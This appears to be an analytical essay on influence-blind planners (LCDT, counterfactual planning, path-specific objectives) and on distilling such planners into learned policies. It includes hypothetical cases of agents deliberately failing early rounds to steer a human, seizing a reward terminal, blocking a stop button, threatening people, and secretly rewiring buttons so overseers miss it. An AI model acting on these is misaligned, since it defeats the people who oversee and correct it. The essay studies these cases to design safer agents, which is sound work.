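# Amortization pressure to distil a fixed planner into a learned policy

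## Planners that ignore part of their own influence

Amortization pressure is the incentive to replace a slow decision procedure with a fast one that has learned to copy it, mostly to save money and time. Here the slow procedure is a planner, a program that works out what would follow from each available action at every decision and then takes the best one. Because repeating this computation for every decision is expensive, a developer has a reason to train a neural network on the planner's choices, which engineers call distillation, and then let the network act alone. For most purposes, the only concern is whether the network copies the planner well enough.

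Several researchers in AI safety have proposed planners that deliberately leave out part of the agent's own influence on the world, such as its influence on people's preferences or decisions. To the extent that these designs are safe, they are safe because of this omission. An agent that plans as though it could not change a person's preferences expects to gain nothing from trying. A policy distilled from such a planner may not keep the omission. Whether it does depends first on exactly what the planner omits, and how.

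### Models, planners and causal diagrams

A *world model* is a learned model that predicts what follows from an action. A *fixed planner* is hand-written code that uses the world model to score candidate actions and picks the best. Training changes the world model but not this code. A *policy* is a function from what the agent observes to an action. A planner and its world model together fit this definition, but the word usually means a neural network that outputs the action directly.

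Paths of influence are usually drawn as a causal diagram, in which nodes stand for things that can vary, arrows stand for direct causation, and no chain of arrows forms a loop. Intervening on a node can affect only what lies downstream of it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses an example from Judea Pearl in which a burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm, and the alarm prompts a call from the security company. Disabling the alarm affects whether the company calls, but not whether there is a burglar.

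A causal influence diagram is a causal diagram with two special kinds of node. Decision nodes represent the agent's choices, and the arrows into them show what the agent can observe when it chooses. Utility nodes represent the quantities whose expected sum the agent tries to maximise. All other nodes are chance nodes.

### Two headlines

Suppose that a news site's recommender shows a reader either headline A or headline B, and that its designers score it by the expected number of clicks over today and tomorrow. Headline A has a 0.5 probability of a click today and doesn't change the reader's tastes, so the probability tomorrow is also 0.5. Headline B has a 0.4 probability of a click today, but it shifts the reader's tastes towards the sort of story the site has plenty of, which raises tomorrow's probability to 0.9. The choice of headline therefore affects the score directly through today's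 click and indirectly through the reader's tastes, which affect tomorrow's click.

An ordinary planner counts both routes. It scores B at 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 and A at 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, so it shows B. Nobody told it to influence the reader's tastes, but it picks the option with the highest score, and influencing them raises the score.

If we now delete the arrow from the headline to the tastes, and hold the tastes at the value they would have had if the site had shown A, the default action, tomorrow's click has probability 0.5 whichever headline the planner considers. A still scores 1.0 and B scores only 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, so the planner shows A. Only the planner's model has changed. If the site did show B, the reader's tastes would still shift, and tomorrow's click would have probability 0.9.

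That altered model is the *cut model*, the world model with certain causal paths removed. The tastes are the *protected variable*, a part of the world that the agent should have no incentive to control. *Influence-blindness* is choosing actions as if they had no effect along certain causal paths, even though they do.

The definition looks like this in symbols. Write U for the score, a for a candidate action, and Z(a) for the value the protected variable would take if the agent did a. An ordinary planner picks the action that maximises

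E[ U(a, Z(a)) ],

where E stands for the expected value. A blind planner picks the action that maximises

E[ U(a, Z(ā)) ],

where ā is the default action. The candidate action appears twice in the first expression and once in the second, and this is the whole difference between them.

A few things follow that are easy to get wrong. Blindness concerns choice and not knowledge. The world model may predict perfectly well that B shifts tastes, and the planner may observe the reader's present tastes and adapt to them when they change for some other reason. Nor does a blind planner try to keep tastes constant, since it has no term in its score for doing so. And blindness is always relative to particular paths. Take a headline C that draws 0.4 today and carries an offer of a subscription, which raises tomorrow's probability to 0.7 without touching anybody's tastes. The blind planner shows C, at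 1.1 against 1.0 for A, because the path through the subscription is still there. (A planner with a short time horizon, which is a different restriction, might count today's click alone and show A.)

The choice of default doesn't affect the result in this example. If the designers had chosen B as the default, both headlines would have received 0.9 for tomorrow, and A would still have won by 1.4 to 1.3. The choice matters when an action's value depends on the state of the protected variable, for example when a headline appeals only to readers whose tastes have already shifted.

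### Three ways of making the cut

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes lonely causal decision theory (LCDT), the bluntest of these approaches, as a guard against deception. Like ordinary causal decision theory, LCDT scores an action by what the action causes. But it first cuts the last link in every path in the causal diagram from the agent's decision to any other decision, whether by a person, another machine or the agent itself later. The agent instead predicts those decisions using a fixed prior over its own action, meaning a set of probabilities for what it will do. In the cut model, people therefore respond to a general expectation of what the agent does, and the action it actually takes can't influence them.

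The argument for so wide a cut is that nobody can yet define deception well enough to forbid it by name, so a designer might do better to forbid something broader that includes it. Deceiving people is a way of influencing their decisions, so an agent that assigns itself no such influence has no reason to deceive them. In one of the post's test problems, an agent earns utility in each round by matching what a human does, and it knows what that will be in every round but the last. If it gets all the earlier rounds wrong, the human will copy it in the final round, and the payoff for that outweighs the earlier losses. A causal planner therefore fails on purpose until the last round. An LCDT planner has no link from its early answers to the human's later behaviour, so it answers each round as well as it can. Loosening the rule to let influence pass through just one other decision before cutting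 it brings back the deliberate failure.

In the two-headline example, the reader is an agent and a click is the reader's decision. Applied strictly, LCDT therefore cuts the link from the headline to today's click as well as the route to tomorrow's, which leaves the recommender no grounds for preferring either headline. It shows A for the right reason only if the designers treat today's click as a mechanism and label tomorrow's reader as an agent. Koen Holtman drew the same distinction in a comment on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*. When a person in the environment supplies the reward, every policy scores equally well in the cut model, and the agent stops responding to its reward at all. LCDT may perform very well if the reward instead comes from a sensor that the designers do not label as an agent, and it then removes much of the incentive to manipulate bystanders.

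In Holtman's own design, the designer chooses which links to remove. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an agent with two diagrams. The agent acts and gathers observations in the *learning world*, and computes its best action in the *planning world*, which is a model inside the agent. The learning system supplies a function that predicts how the environment responds to actions. The designer draws the layout of the planning world around that function by hand, and may make it differ from reality. The agent finds the best action in the planning world and performs it in the real one.

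Holtman's main example is an agent with an input terminal, through which people can correct its reward function while it runs. The agent can either make ten paperclips or seize the terminal and type in a new reward function that pays 10^10000 per step. If the planning world is accurate, each step's reward comes from the function the terminal holds at that step, so seizing the terminal earns far more. Even a 1% chance of overpowering the people who guard it would make the attempt worthwhile. He reroutes the arrows so that every future reward in the planning world comes from the function the terminal holds now. Seizing the terminal then earns nothing in the first step and has no advantage in the next, so the agent makes paperclips.

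He also gives a test for whether an edit has worked. The agent is *indifferent* to a variable if overwriting that variable in the planning world never changes the expected utility, whatever replaces it. The agent is guaranteed to be indifferent to a variable downstream of its decision if the diagram has no directed path from a decision, through that variable, to a utility node. For the recommender, the edit would make tomorrow's click depend on today's tastes instead of tomorrow's, and the planner would show A. An edit that produces indifference always exists, because deleting every utility node makes the agent indifferent to everything. That also makes the agent useless, so the difficulty is finding an edit that leaves it able to do its job.

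The most exact treatment comes from Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, who call the protected variable *delicate state*. They divide the state of the world into a delicate part Z and a robust part S, which the agent may influence as it likes. The agent then maximises

E[ U(a, π, Z(ā)) ].

This is the expected return if the agent takes action a now and follows the policy π afterwards, while Z takes the values it would have taken under the default action ā. Apart from a constant that is the same for every action, it equals the path-specific effect of a on the return, which is the part of the effect that travels along the permitted paths. Farquhar and colleagues use it as an objective for training agents, but a fixed planner could also use it as its score.

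They use an exact definition of the incentive that the cut should remove. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X if, when it acts optimally, its expected utility would change were X to take the value it would have had under some other action. The ordinary recommender has a control incentive on tastes, because its best action is B, worth 1.3, and the total would fall to 0.9 if tastes took the value they would have had under A. In the cut model, the best action is A, worth 1.0, and the total cannot change because tastes have the same value whichever headline the planner considers. A diagram with a single decision admits a control incentive on X exactly when a directed path runs from the action through X to utility.

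The designer still has to specify what value Z would have taken under the default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a default policy that people trust or, failing that, using a rule for how Z tends to change on its own or holding it at its present value. The value must not depend on the agent's action even indirectly, or the incentive returns. They also note that no experiment can identify these path-specific effects beyond one time step, because some intermediate variable would have to respond to the real action along the path being kept and to the default action along the path being removed. A simulator can compute both responses, given some further assumptions. A designer who wants to remove a path therefore needs a model, which a planning agent already has.

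When the protected variable is an instruction from a human overseer, the same construction is called *causal indifference*. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, class it as a path-specific objective and trace it to a 2016 proposal by Jessica Taylor. For example, a chatbot might be trained to keep people talking, while a user may tell it to shut down. The older remedy, utility indifference, gives the agent a compensating reward when the shutdown instruction comes, so that it is indifferent to whether the instruction is given. But such an agent has no reason to maintain equipment that it would use only in a shutdown, or to avoid building other agents that resist one. Causal indifference scores the agent with the instruction set from outside, so the agent benefits from being ready for any instruction. According to Carey and Everitt, this fixes both problems while still removing the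 incentive to influence the instruction. However, it gives the agent no reason to keep the human properly informed.

The three designs overlap a good deal. Holtman regards LCDT agents as a subset of counterfactual planners, and freezing a variable in a path-specific objective has the same effect on the recommender as rerouting an arrow in a planning world. In practice, the designs differ in who chooses the paths to cut. LCDT cuts every path that leads to an agent, so the designer only has to identify the agents, whereas the other two require the designer to name what needs protecting. Naming what to protect looks like the only workable approach for a recommender, because a recommender is useless unless it can count on affecting clicks.

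### Why the rule stays outside the network

In any of these fixed planners, the cut is specified by hand, either in the code or in the layout of the model that the code uses, so no network has to learn it.

One advantage of this design is that people can read it. An engineer who wants to know whether the recommender plans to change tastes can check the diagram and see that no arrow runs from the headline to the tastes. Holtman compares this design with an earlier agent of his, which behaves identically to the one with the input terminal but relies on a complicated balancing term in the reward function. Showing that the earlier agent was safe took dense mathematical proofs, but the same properties are visible in the diagram of the planning-world version. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* expresses a similar hope that an overseer might check both whether a system decides by something like LCDT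 and whether its labelled causal model is acceptable.

The other advantage is that training does not restore the missing arrow, because the arrow's absence is not something that training adjusts. The world model learns from its prediction errors. When a reader who saw headline B comes back and clicks more than expected, the model becomes more accurate about how B shifts tastes, but the planner still discards that information. In LCDT, likewise, the cuts apply only at the moment of decision, so the agent can keep and improve an accurate model of how it affects others. Evan Hubinger, defending the theory in the comments, argued further that although the agent may well know the links exist, it would not choose to rewrite itself to use them. A rewrite would help only through the agent's own later decisions, and LCDT cuts the links to those too.

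Unlike a fixed planner, a neural network that has learned from examples to ignore part of its own influence stores that behaviour somewhere in its weights, where nobody can simply look it up and further training may alter it.

The first advantage is limited even for a planner, because people can read the rule but may not be able to read the model it operates on. Holtman allows that the learned part of a planning world may be almost a black box. A missing arrow between two nodes in the diagram is informative only if the nodes represent what their labels suggest.

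### What the cut does not prevent

Suppose the site acquires a headline D, which draws a click today with probability 0.6 but puts the reader off news in general, so that tomorrow's probability falls to 0.1. The blind planner assumes tomorrow's probability stays at 0.5, so it scores D at 1.1 and shows it ahead of A. The true total is 0.7, so an ordinary planner would not have shown D. Blindness removes the planner's reason to avoid damaging people's tastes as well as its reason to manipulate them.

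Farquhar and colleagues say their method makes an agent safe only if the protected variable is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare such a variable to a puzzle box, which comes apart under the right pressure in the right places but survives random fumbling, or even use as a mallet. Reader preferences may not be stable in this sense. They tested the method on a simulated recommendation service built by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users grow fonder of whatever they see, and every ten steps copies of the most successful recommender networks replace the worst. This selection rewards networks for making their users predictable. The agents are trained networks, and the path-specific objective serves as the selection score, so the experiment tests the objective and not a planner. When the score held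 preferences at a default, users' actual preferences drifted less over 100 runs than under the ordinary score, and all three kinds of default worked about equally well. But preferences still drifted. Even a recommender that chose at random shifted them somewhat, and an accurate one shifts them faster with no incentive to do so, because it keeps showing people what they already like.

They reply that some things probably are stable enough. Political beliefs already withstand pressure from many directions, and a reward function's implementation can be in an isolated part of the system. That is a reasonable hope, though they concede that stability seems hard to prove and is an empirical matter of degree. For a recommender, this is the assumption I would least like to rely on.

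Counterfactual planning can also leave an agent with reasons to interfere with its controls. The agent with the input terminal is indifferent to the terminal's signal but still has a reason to take its metal, which would make good paperclips. Holtman proposes putting the terminal far from the factory and keeping cheaper scrap close at hand. He also describes a related agent with a stop button, where removing the direct incentive to block access to the button leaves an indirect one. The button has no effect in the planning world, so the agent has no direct reason to defend itself against it. But the planning world contains models of people, and the agent might find that threatening them gets more paperclips made, and that the threats work better once it has blocked access to the button.

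LCDT needs a model in which the nodes that are agents are labelled as such, and its guarantees fail wherever the labels are wrong. If the model represents a person as a collection of parts, none of which is an agent by itself, LCDT will not stop the planner from deceiving them. There are two responses to this problem, though neither provides a method for labelling agents. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* suggests that large language models may form the concept of an agent because so much of their training text relies on it, and that imitating how humans attribute intentions might produce cautious labels, because humans see agents nearly everywhere. Holtman commented on the post that imperfect labels would still suppress some forms of manipulation.

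Path-specific objectives shift the same burden to other parts of the design. The designer must draw the causal graph, decide which variables deserve protection, which is partly a moral question, and observe those variables well enough to model them. Suppose the designer cuts the path that runs through a reader's tastes. If the world model also contains the reader's browsing history, and tomorrow's click depends directly on that history, then the path from today's headline through the history to tomorrow's click remains, and the planner can still choose headlines to shape the reader's later behavior.

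A commenter on LCDT raised a neater way around the labels. If a person is going to press button A or button B, the agent can swap the wiring. This doesn't influence which button the person presses, so no cut applies, but it determines what the press does. A reply in the thread argued that such an agent would have no reason to hide the rewiring, since in its model nothing it does can affect an overseer's decisions. On this argument, overseers would see the rewiring during training. The commenter accepted this for many cases but doubted it would help where overseers fail to notice the change.

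### The kite

The sharpest dispute over LCDT is about whether the cut model makes sense at all. Joe Collman raised the objection in the comments under *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, using the example of a man flying a kite. The agent can remark on the weather or burn the kite. The man can move the kite left, move it right, or gesticulate angrily, and the agent starts by giving each a probability of one third. Under LCDT, the agent assumes that its action cannot change what the man does, or even what he is able to do. So if it burns the kite, it must predict either that the fire has no effect, or that the kite is almost certainly gone and the man is still likely to be flying it. Collman worried that the same contradiction would arise almost everywhere, because nearly every action with any consequences changes what somebody can do later.

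Holtman agreed that the prediction would be odd, and pictured the man miming, perhaps holding a string with nothing on the end. But he would not call this a contradiction, because a causal model with a link cut still returns a score for every action. He thought the risk was that the scores may be rubbish, particularly since the cut can give the learned parts of the model combinations of inputs that never occurred in training. He thought his own planning worlds had less of this problem, because they change the software that the agent runs and leave the physical world outside it unchanged.

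Hubinger accepted the incoherence. He argued that it appears only at the moment of decision, so the agent can still learn an accurate model and do useful things that don't depend on influencing anybody. Collman replied with the example of an agent that deletes itself to free disk space because it assumes its future self will produce the same output regardless. Hubinger answered that LCDT is meant to produce an agent that never deceives, not one with good aims, and that an agent that would delete itself would do so openly in training, where the developers could correct it.

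I do not think this settles the matter in Hubinger's favour. It does establish that an incoherent model can be harmless with respect to deception, which was the aim.

It leaves open how a developer would find an LCDT agent that behaves well in training, which was Collman's remaining doubt. Any cut model, not just LCDT's, contains some version of the man with the missing kite, because it combines the consequences of one action with the value a protected variable would have under another. In the two-headline example, the mismatch is mild because the reader has seen B but has the tastes of somebody who saw A. The mismatch gets worse as the protected variable becomes more entangled with the rest of the world.

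### What blindness costs

An LCDT agent has no reason to ask a person to open a door, because asking works only by influencing the person's decision, and the agent's model cuts that influence. For the same reason, it is indifferent between answers that a human will judge, even if it knows which answer the human wants.

Such a planner is also worse at long plans, to a degree that depends on its prior over its own later actions. If its prior is that it will do nothing after the present moment, it will never start a plan with several steps. If its prior is that it will probably continue building a factory once someone has started, it may start building one, provided that the result does not depend on any other agent.

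*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* accepts these losses and proposes a narrower use, in which the agent would simulate another system and output what that system would do. The preferred candidate is HCH, an idealised arrangement in which a simulated human answers questions by consulting further simulated humans. Matching HCH's answer doesn't require influencing anyone, so an agent that ignores its influence on others can still do this task. Collman objected that an efficient simulation of people would itself contain parts that count as agents, and that LCDT would then misjudge its own adjustments to the simulation. Hubinger agreed that this was a real concern.

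Path-specific objectives are more selective, and how much reward they give up depends on how much of it ran through the protected variable. Farquhar and colleagues give a deliberately extreme example in which an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can barge them into the river. An ordinary agent does so and collects 10. If the person's position is protected, the agent takes the long route and collects 1. The designers wanted this behaviour, since the example assumes that the reward function leaves out something they care about. If a corrected score subtracted 11 for the barging, the ordinary agent would end up at −1 and the other agent would still have 1.

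When the blind agent takes a random action one time in ten, it sometimes knocks the person into the river by accident and then uses the short route, which is now open. Its average reward rises to 1.43. In the recommendation experiment, the path-specific objective did not meaningfully reduce accuracy and added less than 15% to training time.

The recommender with two headlines falls in between. It gets 1.0 expected clicks out of a possible 1.3, a loss of about 23%. The blind rule itself causes this loss, so a network that copies the planner faithfully will lose the same 0.3 clicks. A network that gets more clicks than the planner has either found a better policy using the permitted paths or begun to use the path that the planner ignored.

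## How a planner is turned into a network, and what that saves

A network trained to copy the planner's choices can pick headlines by itself, so the developer can switch off the world model, the cut and the scoring code.

### Direct and amortized optimization

The planner is a *direct* optimizer, because it searches for the best action afresh in each situation. More computing time lets it search further, but it keeps nothing from one decision to the next, so it repeats the full search when a situation recurs. An *amortized* optimizer does the heavy computation beforehand. Training fits a function that maps situations to solutions, using many examples of good solutions. A new situation then requires only one evaluation of that function.

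Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, gives the general form. Let x be the situation and y the action, and let f(y; x) be the quantity to minimise, which for a planner is the score with its sign reversed. The best action depends on the situation:

y*(x) = argmin over y of f(y; x).

A direct optimizer solves this problem again for each x. An amortized model ŷ(x) approximates the mapping from x to y*(x). The developer can train it on solutions a solver has already found, or adjust it until its outputs score well under f. "Amortization" here means spreading the computation needed for optimization over many uses. The term entered machine learning through variational inference, a family of methods for approximating probability distributions.

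Amos also separates *fully amortized* models, which never use f after training, from *semi-amortized* ones, which still do, for example by producing a starting point that a solver then improves. This difference matters for a blind planner because the cut is part of f. A fully amortized copy acts without f, so any blindness it has must have entered its weights during training.

In one of the tutorial's examples, a network trained on images of handwritten digits handles a batch of 1,024 optimization problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality takes about 8 seconds. Amos reports a 25,000-fold speed-up, though these rounded figures give 20,000. Amortizing is also the usual way to build a controller, so a developer who distils a planner is following standard practice. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, relies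 almost exclusively on learned policies because a policy often has to act quickly.

### Why each decision costs so much

Suppose the news site has 20 headlines to choose from each day and its planner looks four days ahead. There are 20⁴ = 160,000 possible sequences of headlines. If the planner also considers whether the reader clicks each day, every day multiplies the possibilities by 40, and four days give 2.56 million. A fifth day brings the total to about 102 million. In general, b possibilities at each of d steps give b^d futures, so the total grows faster with depth than with the number of options.

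Practical planners examine only some branches. *Monte Carlo tree search*, the usual method for board games, runs a fixed number of simulated futures. Each simulation starts from the present situation and follows the actions that look most promising so far until it leaves the part of the tree already explored. It then estimates how good the new situation is and uses that estimate to update the value of every action along the route. When the simulations run out, the planner takes the action it tried most often. Because the designer sets the number of simulations, a harder problem doesn't automatically take longer, but the planner will make worse decisions unless the designer raises that number.

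*Policy Gradient Search* (Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues, 2019) points out that tree search works only if the simulations keep returning to the same situations, which they rarely do when there are too many branches. If the branches are the agent's own options, a learned policy can help by steering the search away from weak ones. It can't help if they are chance outcomes, because the planner doesn't choose which one happens.

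Planning in a cut model can require more computation. For a path-specific score, the planner has to simulate the default action as well as the candidates. When outcomes are predictable, this adds little computation, because one simulation of the default serves for all 20 headlines. When outcomes are random, the planner has to simulate each future together with its default counterpart, using the same chance events for both, such as the same reader on the same news day. This can roughly double the computation per future. A designer who holds tastes at their present value avoids the extra work, and the overhead was small in Farquhar and colleagues' recommendation experiment.

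Lonely causal decision theory brings a different expense, because its planner has to average each person's predicted decision over its prior:

P(h) = Σ p(a′) · P(h | a′),

where h is a person's decision, a′ runs over the actions the agent might take, and p(a′) is the prior probability of each. With 20 possible actions, the planner needs 20 predictions for each person before it can score anything, although it can reuse the resulting average for every candidate action. Those averaged decisions then enter the search as chance. Five people with three possible responses each give 243 combinations. An ordinary planner faces the same combinations, but it predicts the response to one particular action, which may be nearly certain, so it can neglect most of them. An average over 20 actions will usually leave more of the combinations with a real probability, and a learned policy cannot prune these.

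### When copying pays for itself

Whether distillation saves money depends on how many decisions the network will make. If C is the cost of producing the network, c₁ the planner's cost per decision and c₂ the network's, the developer breaks even after

N = C / (c₁ − c₂)

decisions. C has two parts, the cost of running the planner to label n training situations and the cost F of fitting the network to the labels, so C = n·c₁ + F.

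If a planner evaluates a neural network 800 times per decision and a policy needs only one evaluation, the policy saves 799 evaluations per decision. The figure of 800 is realistic for a board game, since Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues ran 800 search iterations per move in their experiments. Labelling a million decisions with the planner takes 800 million evaluations. If fitting the network takes the equivalent of another 200 million, the total is a billion, and the developer breaks even after 1,000,000,000 / 799, or about 1.25 million decisions.

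The allowance for fitting is fairly generous. In a training step, the backward pass takes about twice as long as the forward pass, so each example takes about as long as three evaluations. Two hundred million evaluations are therefore enough for about 67 passes through the million examples.

A site that makes ten million decisions a day would save as many evaluations as training used in three hours. Over a year, the planner would use 2.92 trillion evaluations and the network 4.65 billion, including training, or about 630 times fewer. A machine that makes one decision a minute would need nearly two and a half years to make up for the training, so its developer might reasonably keep using the planner.

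Two changes to the example make distillation look even better:

| Situation | Cost of producing the network | Saving per decision | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner uses 800 evaluations; developer pays for a million labels | 1.0 billion | 799 | 1.25 million |
| Cut model doubles the cost of planning | 1.8 billion | 1,599 | 1.13 million |
| Planner is already in service and its logged decisions serve as labels | 0.2 billion | 799 | 250,000 |

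If a planner needs more compute, producing the labels takes more compute too, but the saving on every later decision grows by the same factor. So if the cut makes planning slower, it also strengthens the incentive to get rid of the planner. The last row probably describes the most common case, in which a developer launches with the planner, perhaps intending to keep it, and collects training data as a by-product. The developer can then distil the planner later using only the compute needed to fit the network.

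The calculation assumes that one round of training is enough. News and readers change, and a site that needed a million new labels every week would have to make about 180,000 decisions a day before the network saved anything overall. The calculation also assumes that the network's decisions are as good as the planner's, so a full account would subtract any loss from worse decisions.

### Plain policy distillation

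In the simplest method, the teacher stays fixed, the developer collects a set of its decisions, and a student network learns to reproduce them. Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) applied this method to Atari games in *Policy Distillation*. Their teachers were networks that estimated the future score from each possible joystick action and took the action with the highest estimate, so the experiment measures how far a policy can shrink, not what a developer saves by dropping a search. But the student needs only a list of situations with a number for each action from the teacher, and a planner can also supply that.

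They compared three ways of using those numbers. A student can learn only which action scored best, learn to predict the numbers themselves by minimizing the squared error, or learn to match probabilities computed from them. To compute the probabilities, the developer divides each score by a *temperature* τ and applies the softmax function, which makes each action's probability proportional to exp(score/τ).

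In the headline example, the blind planner scored C, the headline with the subscription offer, at 1.1, A at 1.0 and B at 0.9. At a temperature of τ = 1, their probabilities are 37%, 33% and 30%, in that order, so the student gets little indication that C is the right answer. At τ = 0.1, they are 67%, 24% and 9%. At τ = 0.01, which Rusu and colleagues found best for Atari, C gets practically all of the probability, but two actions with almost identical scores would still split it.

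On the game Breakout, students the same size as the teacher reached 34% of its score when they predicted the numbers, 78% when they learned only the best action, and 95% when they matched the sharpened probabilities. On Q\*bert, all three kinds of student beat the teacher, and the third again did best, at 155%. Predicting the numbers worked badly because the best action often leads by a tiny margin, so a student can have a very small squared error and still pick the wrong action. The same problem seems likely with a blind planner whenever the cut leaves its options close together.

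Students with a quarter of the teacher's parameters outperformed it on average over ten games, those with a fifteenth matched it, and the smallest, with 4%, reached 84% of its score. *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* (2025) adapts the same method to the equipment that connects mobile phones to a network, again to produce a much smaller student.

### Training on the student's own situations

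Rusu and colleagues let the teacher play all the games that produced the training data. This is convenient, but the student will make mistakes that the teacher doesn't, and a mistake may lead it into a situation that the teacher never reached and so never labelled.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how a student's mistakes can compound. Suppose the student picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations its teacher visits, a task lasts T steps, and each bad step adds a loss of at most 1. An early mistake can put the student in unfamiliar situations for all the remaining steps. The student has T chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can affect up to T steps, so the extra loss can grow as T²ε. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, the bound is 100, which means the student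 could do badly at every step.

Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The student first trains on examples of the teacher performing the task. Then the student performs the task, and the teacher labels every situation the student reaches with the action the teacher would have taken. The developer adds these labels to the earlier data, retrains the student on all of it, and repeats. Finally, the developer keeps the version that did best on a validation test. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the method as ordinary imitation with an interactive loop for collecting data.

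With enough rounds, the extra cost grows only as uTε, apart from a constant, where ε is the error rate in the situations that the students themselves reach and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. If the teacher can always recover within a few steps, u is small. With u = 1, the extra cost on the 100-step task is now about one mistake. If one wrong action can ruin everything that follows, u may be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before.

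One of their tests distilled a planner that played Super Mario Bros. with full access to the game's internal state and could simulate the exact consequences of its actions. The student saw only features of the screen and consisted of four linear classifiers, one for each button. Students trained only on the planner's own games stopped improving however much data they received. They often got stuck against obstacles because the planner always jumped from some distance away, so its games contained no example of what to do when standing right next to one. The DAgger students eventually learned to get unstuck because they had got stuck in earlier rounds and the planner had labelled those moments. On stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, they averaged 2,980 units, or 3,030 when the planner took some of the actions during the early rounds.

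A planner is a convenient teacher because it can run a search to label any situation that its world model can represent, whereas a human expert has to correct the student's odd situations one at a time. For the recommender, these situations involve readers whom the student has treated differently than the planner would have, and who return with tastes that the planner's choices would not have produced.

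### Expert iteration

Distillation and DAgger both leave the teacher unchanged. Expert iteration also uses the student to improve the teacher's search, then retrains the student on the results. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced the method under that name. DeepMind independently developed the same idea for its Go program, AlphaGo Zero.

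One round begins with a search. Soemers, Piette and colleagues (2020), in *Manipulating the Distributions of Experience used for Self-Play Learning in Expert Iteration*, use a version in which each simulation, on reaching situation s, takes the action a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + k · π(a | s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q(s, a) is the average result of the simulations that have chosen a at s, and N(s, a) is the number of those simulations. N(s) is the number that have chosen any action at s, π(a | s) is the probability that the current student network gives to a, and k is a constant. The second term is large for actions to which the network gives a high probability but which few simulations have tried, and it shrinks as more simulations try them. The search therefore shifts from following the network to following the simulation results.

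The search counts how often it tried each action at the starting point, and the developer turns these *visit counts* into the student's target. If the headline planner runs 800 simulations, of which 480 begin with C, 240 with A and 80 with B, the target p is 0.6 for C, 0.3 for A and 0.1 for B.

Training adjusts the network to reduce the *cross-entropy* between this target and its own output,

−Σ p(a | s) · log π(a | s).

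If the network gives C a probability of 0.5 and the others 0.25 each, the loss is 0.97 (using natural logarithms). It reaches its minimum, 0.90, when the network's probabilities equal the target. The loss penalises the network heavily for giving a low probability to an action that the search tried often, and only lightly for confusing two actions that the search tried about equally.

Many versions also train a value network, or a second output of the policy network, to predict the outcome from a given situation. In a game, the target can be the final result, z, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If V is the predicted chance of winning, the training loss is −z log V − (1 − z) log(1 − V). Some systems use the squared error instead.

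The improved network then goes back into the search. Its policy supplies better first guesses, so the planner spends fewer simulations on poor actions, and its value estimates let a simulation stop early instead of playing on to the end. The planner now finds better actions with the same budget, and these become the next round's targets. The search code doesn't change, so the planner is still fixed in the sense used here, though the networks it uses are different in each round.

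In the version of expert iteration that Anthony, Tian and Barber call *online*, the developer keeps all the earlier labels and adds to them. Without the step that improves the search, this version is DAgger.

### What the student learns from

A student trained in this way learns from the planner's choices, from the value targets, and from the selection of situations in the training data. A single loss combines them:

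Σ over s of w(s) · [policy loss at s + λ · value loss at s],

where w(s) is how often situation s turns up in training and λ sets the weight of the value target. With λ = 0 the student learns the policy alone.

The planner's choices reflect the cut in its model. If the planner ranks C above B because the model omits B's effect on tastes, the visit counts are also higher for C. The student is trained only on the resulting preference, and the labels don't indicate that the missing arrow caused it.

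The developer can take value targets from the planner's own estimate, the observed result, or a mixture of observed rewards and the network's later predictions. The planner's estimate comes from the cut model, but an observed result comes from the real world, where headlines do change tastes, so it can credit the agent with influence that the planner ignored.

The training situations determine where the student has to be accurate. An error in a situation that makes up one example in a million barely affects the loss, so training does little to correct it. Soemers and colleagues tested the choice of situations separately on fourteen board games, keeping the search that produced the training targets the same. They gave short and long games equal weight, sampled the more instructive situations more often, or trained an extra policy to seek out situations where the student and the search disagreed.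 These changes strongly affected early training in some games, but the average improvement was small and a few games ended up worse. A developer who changes only the mix of readers in the training data can therefore end up with a different recommender.

### The Hex experiment

Anthony and colleagues developed expert iteration on Hex, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones and each tries to connect a different pair of opposite sides. They used a 9 by 9 board. The first teacher was a plain tree search that was given only the rules and ran 10,000 simulations per move. The student was a network with 13 convolutional layers, a design common in image recognition.

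They began by collecting 100,000 positions, each from a separate game so that no two would be closely related, and labelling them with the search. One student learned only the move that the search had chosen, and another learned the visit counts, which record how often the search tried each move. Their error rates in predicting the search's move were similar, at 47.0% and 47.7%. Yet the student trained on visit counts, which seems to have made its errors where they mattered less, was stronger by 50 ± 13 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which corresponds to winning about 57% of games against the other.

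The researchers then applied DAgger. They let the student play, took 100,000 new positions from its games, labelled them with the search and retrained, and did this three times. The student gained another 120 Elo points. It then played its teacher without search, using one pass through the network in place of 10,000 simulations, and won 87 of 162 games, which is parity within the margin of error.

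This is a striking result for anyone who has to run the simulations. But a student can match its teacher's results while often choosing different moves, so equal strength is weaker evidence of a faithful copy than it seems. Even the better of the two early students picked a different move from the search in nearly half of the positions.

When the researchers used the student's policy to guide the original search, the guided version beat the original in 97% of games. Consulting the network made the search take about twice as long, but this was a better use of the time than doubling the number of simulations without a network, which raised the win rate only to 56%.

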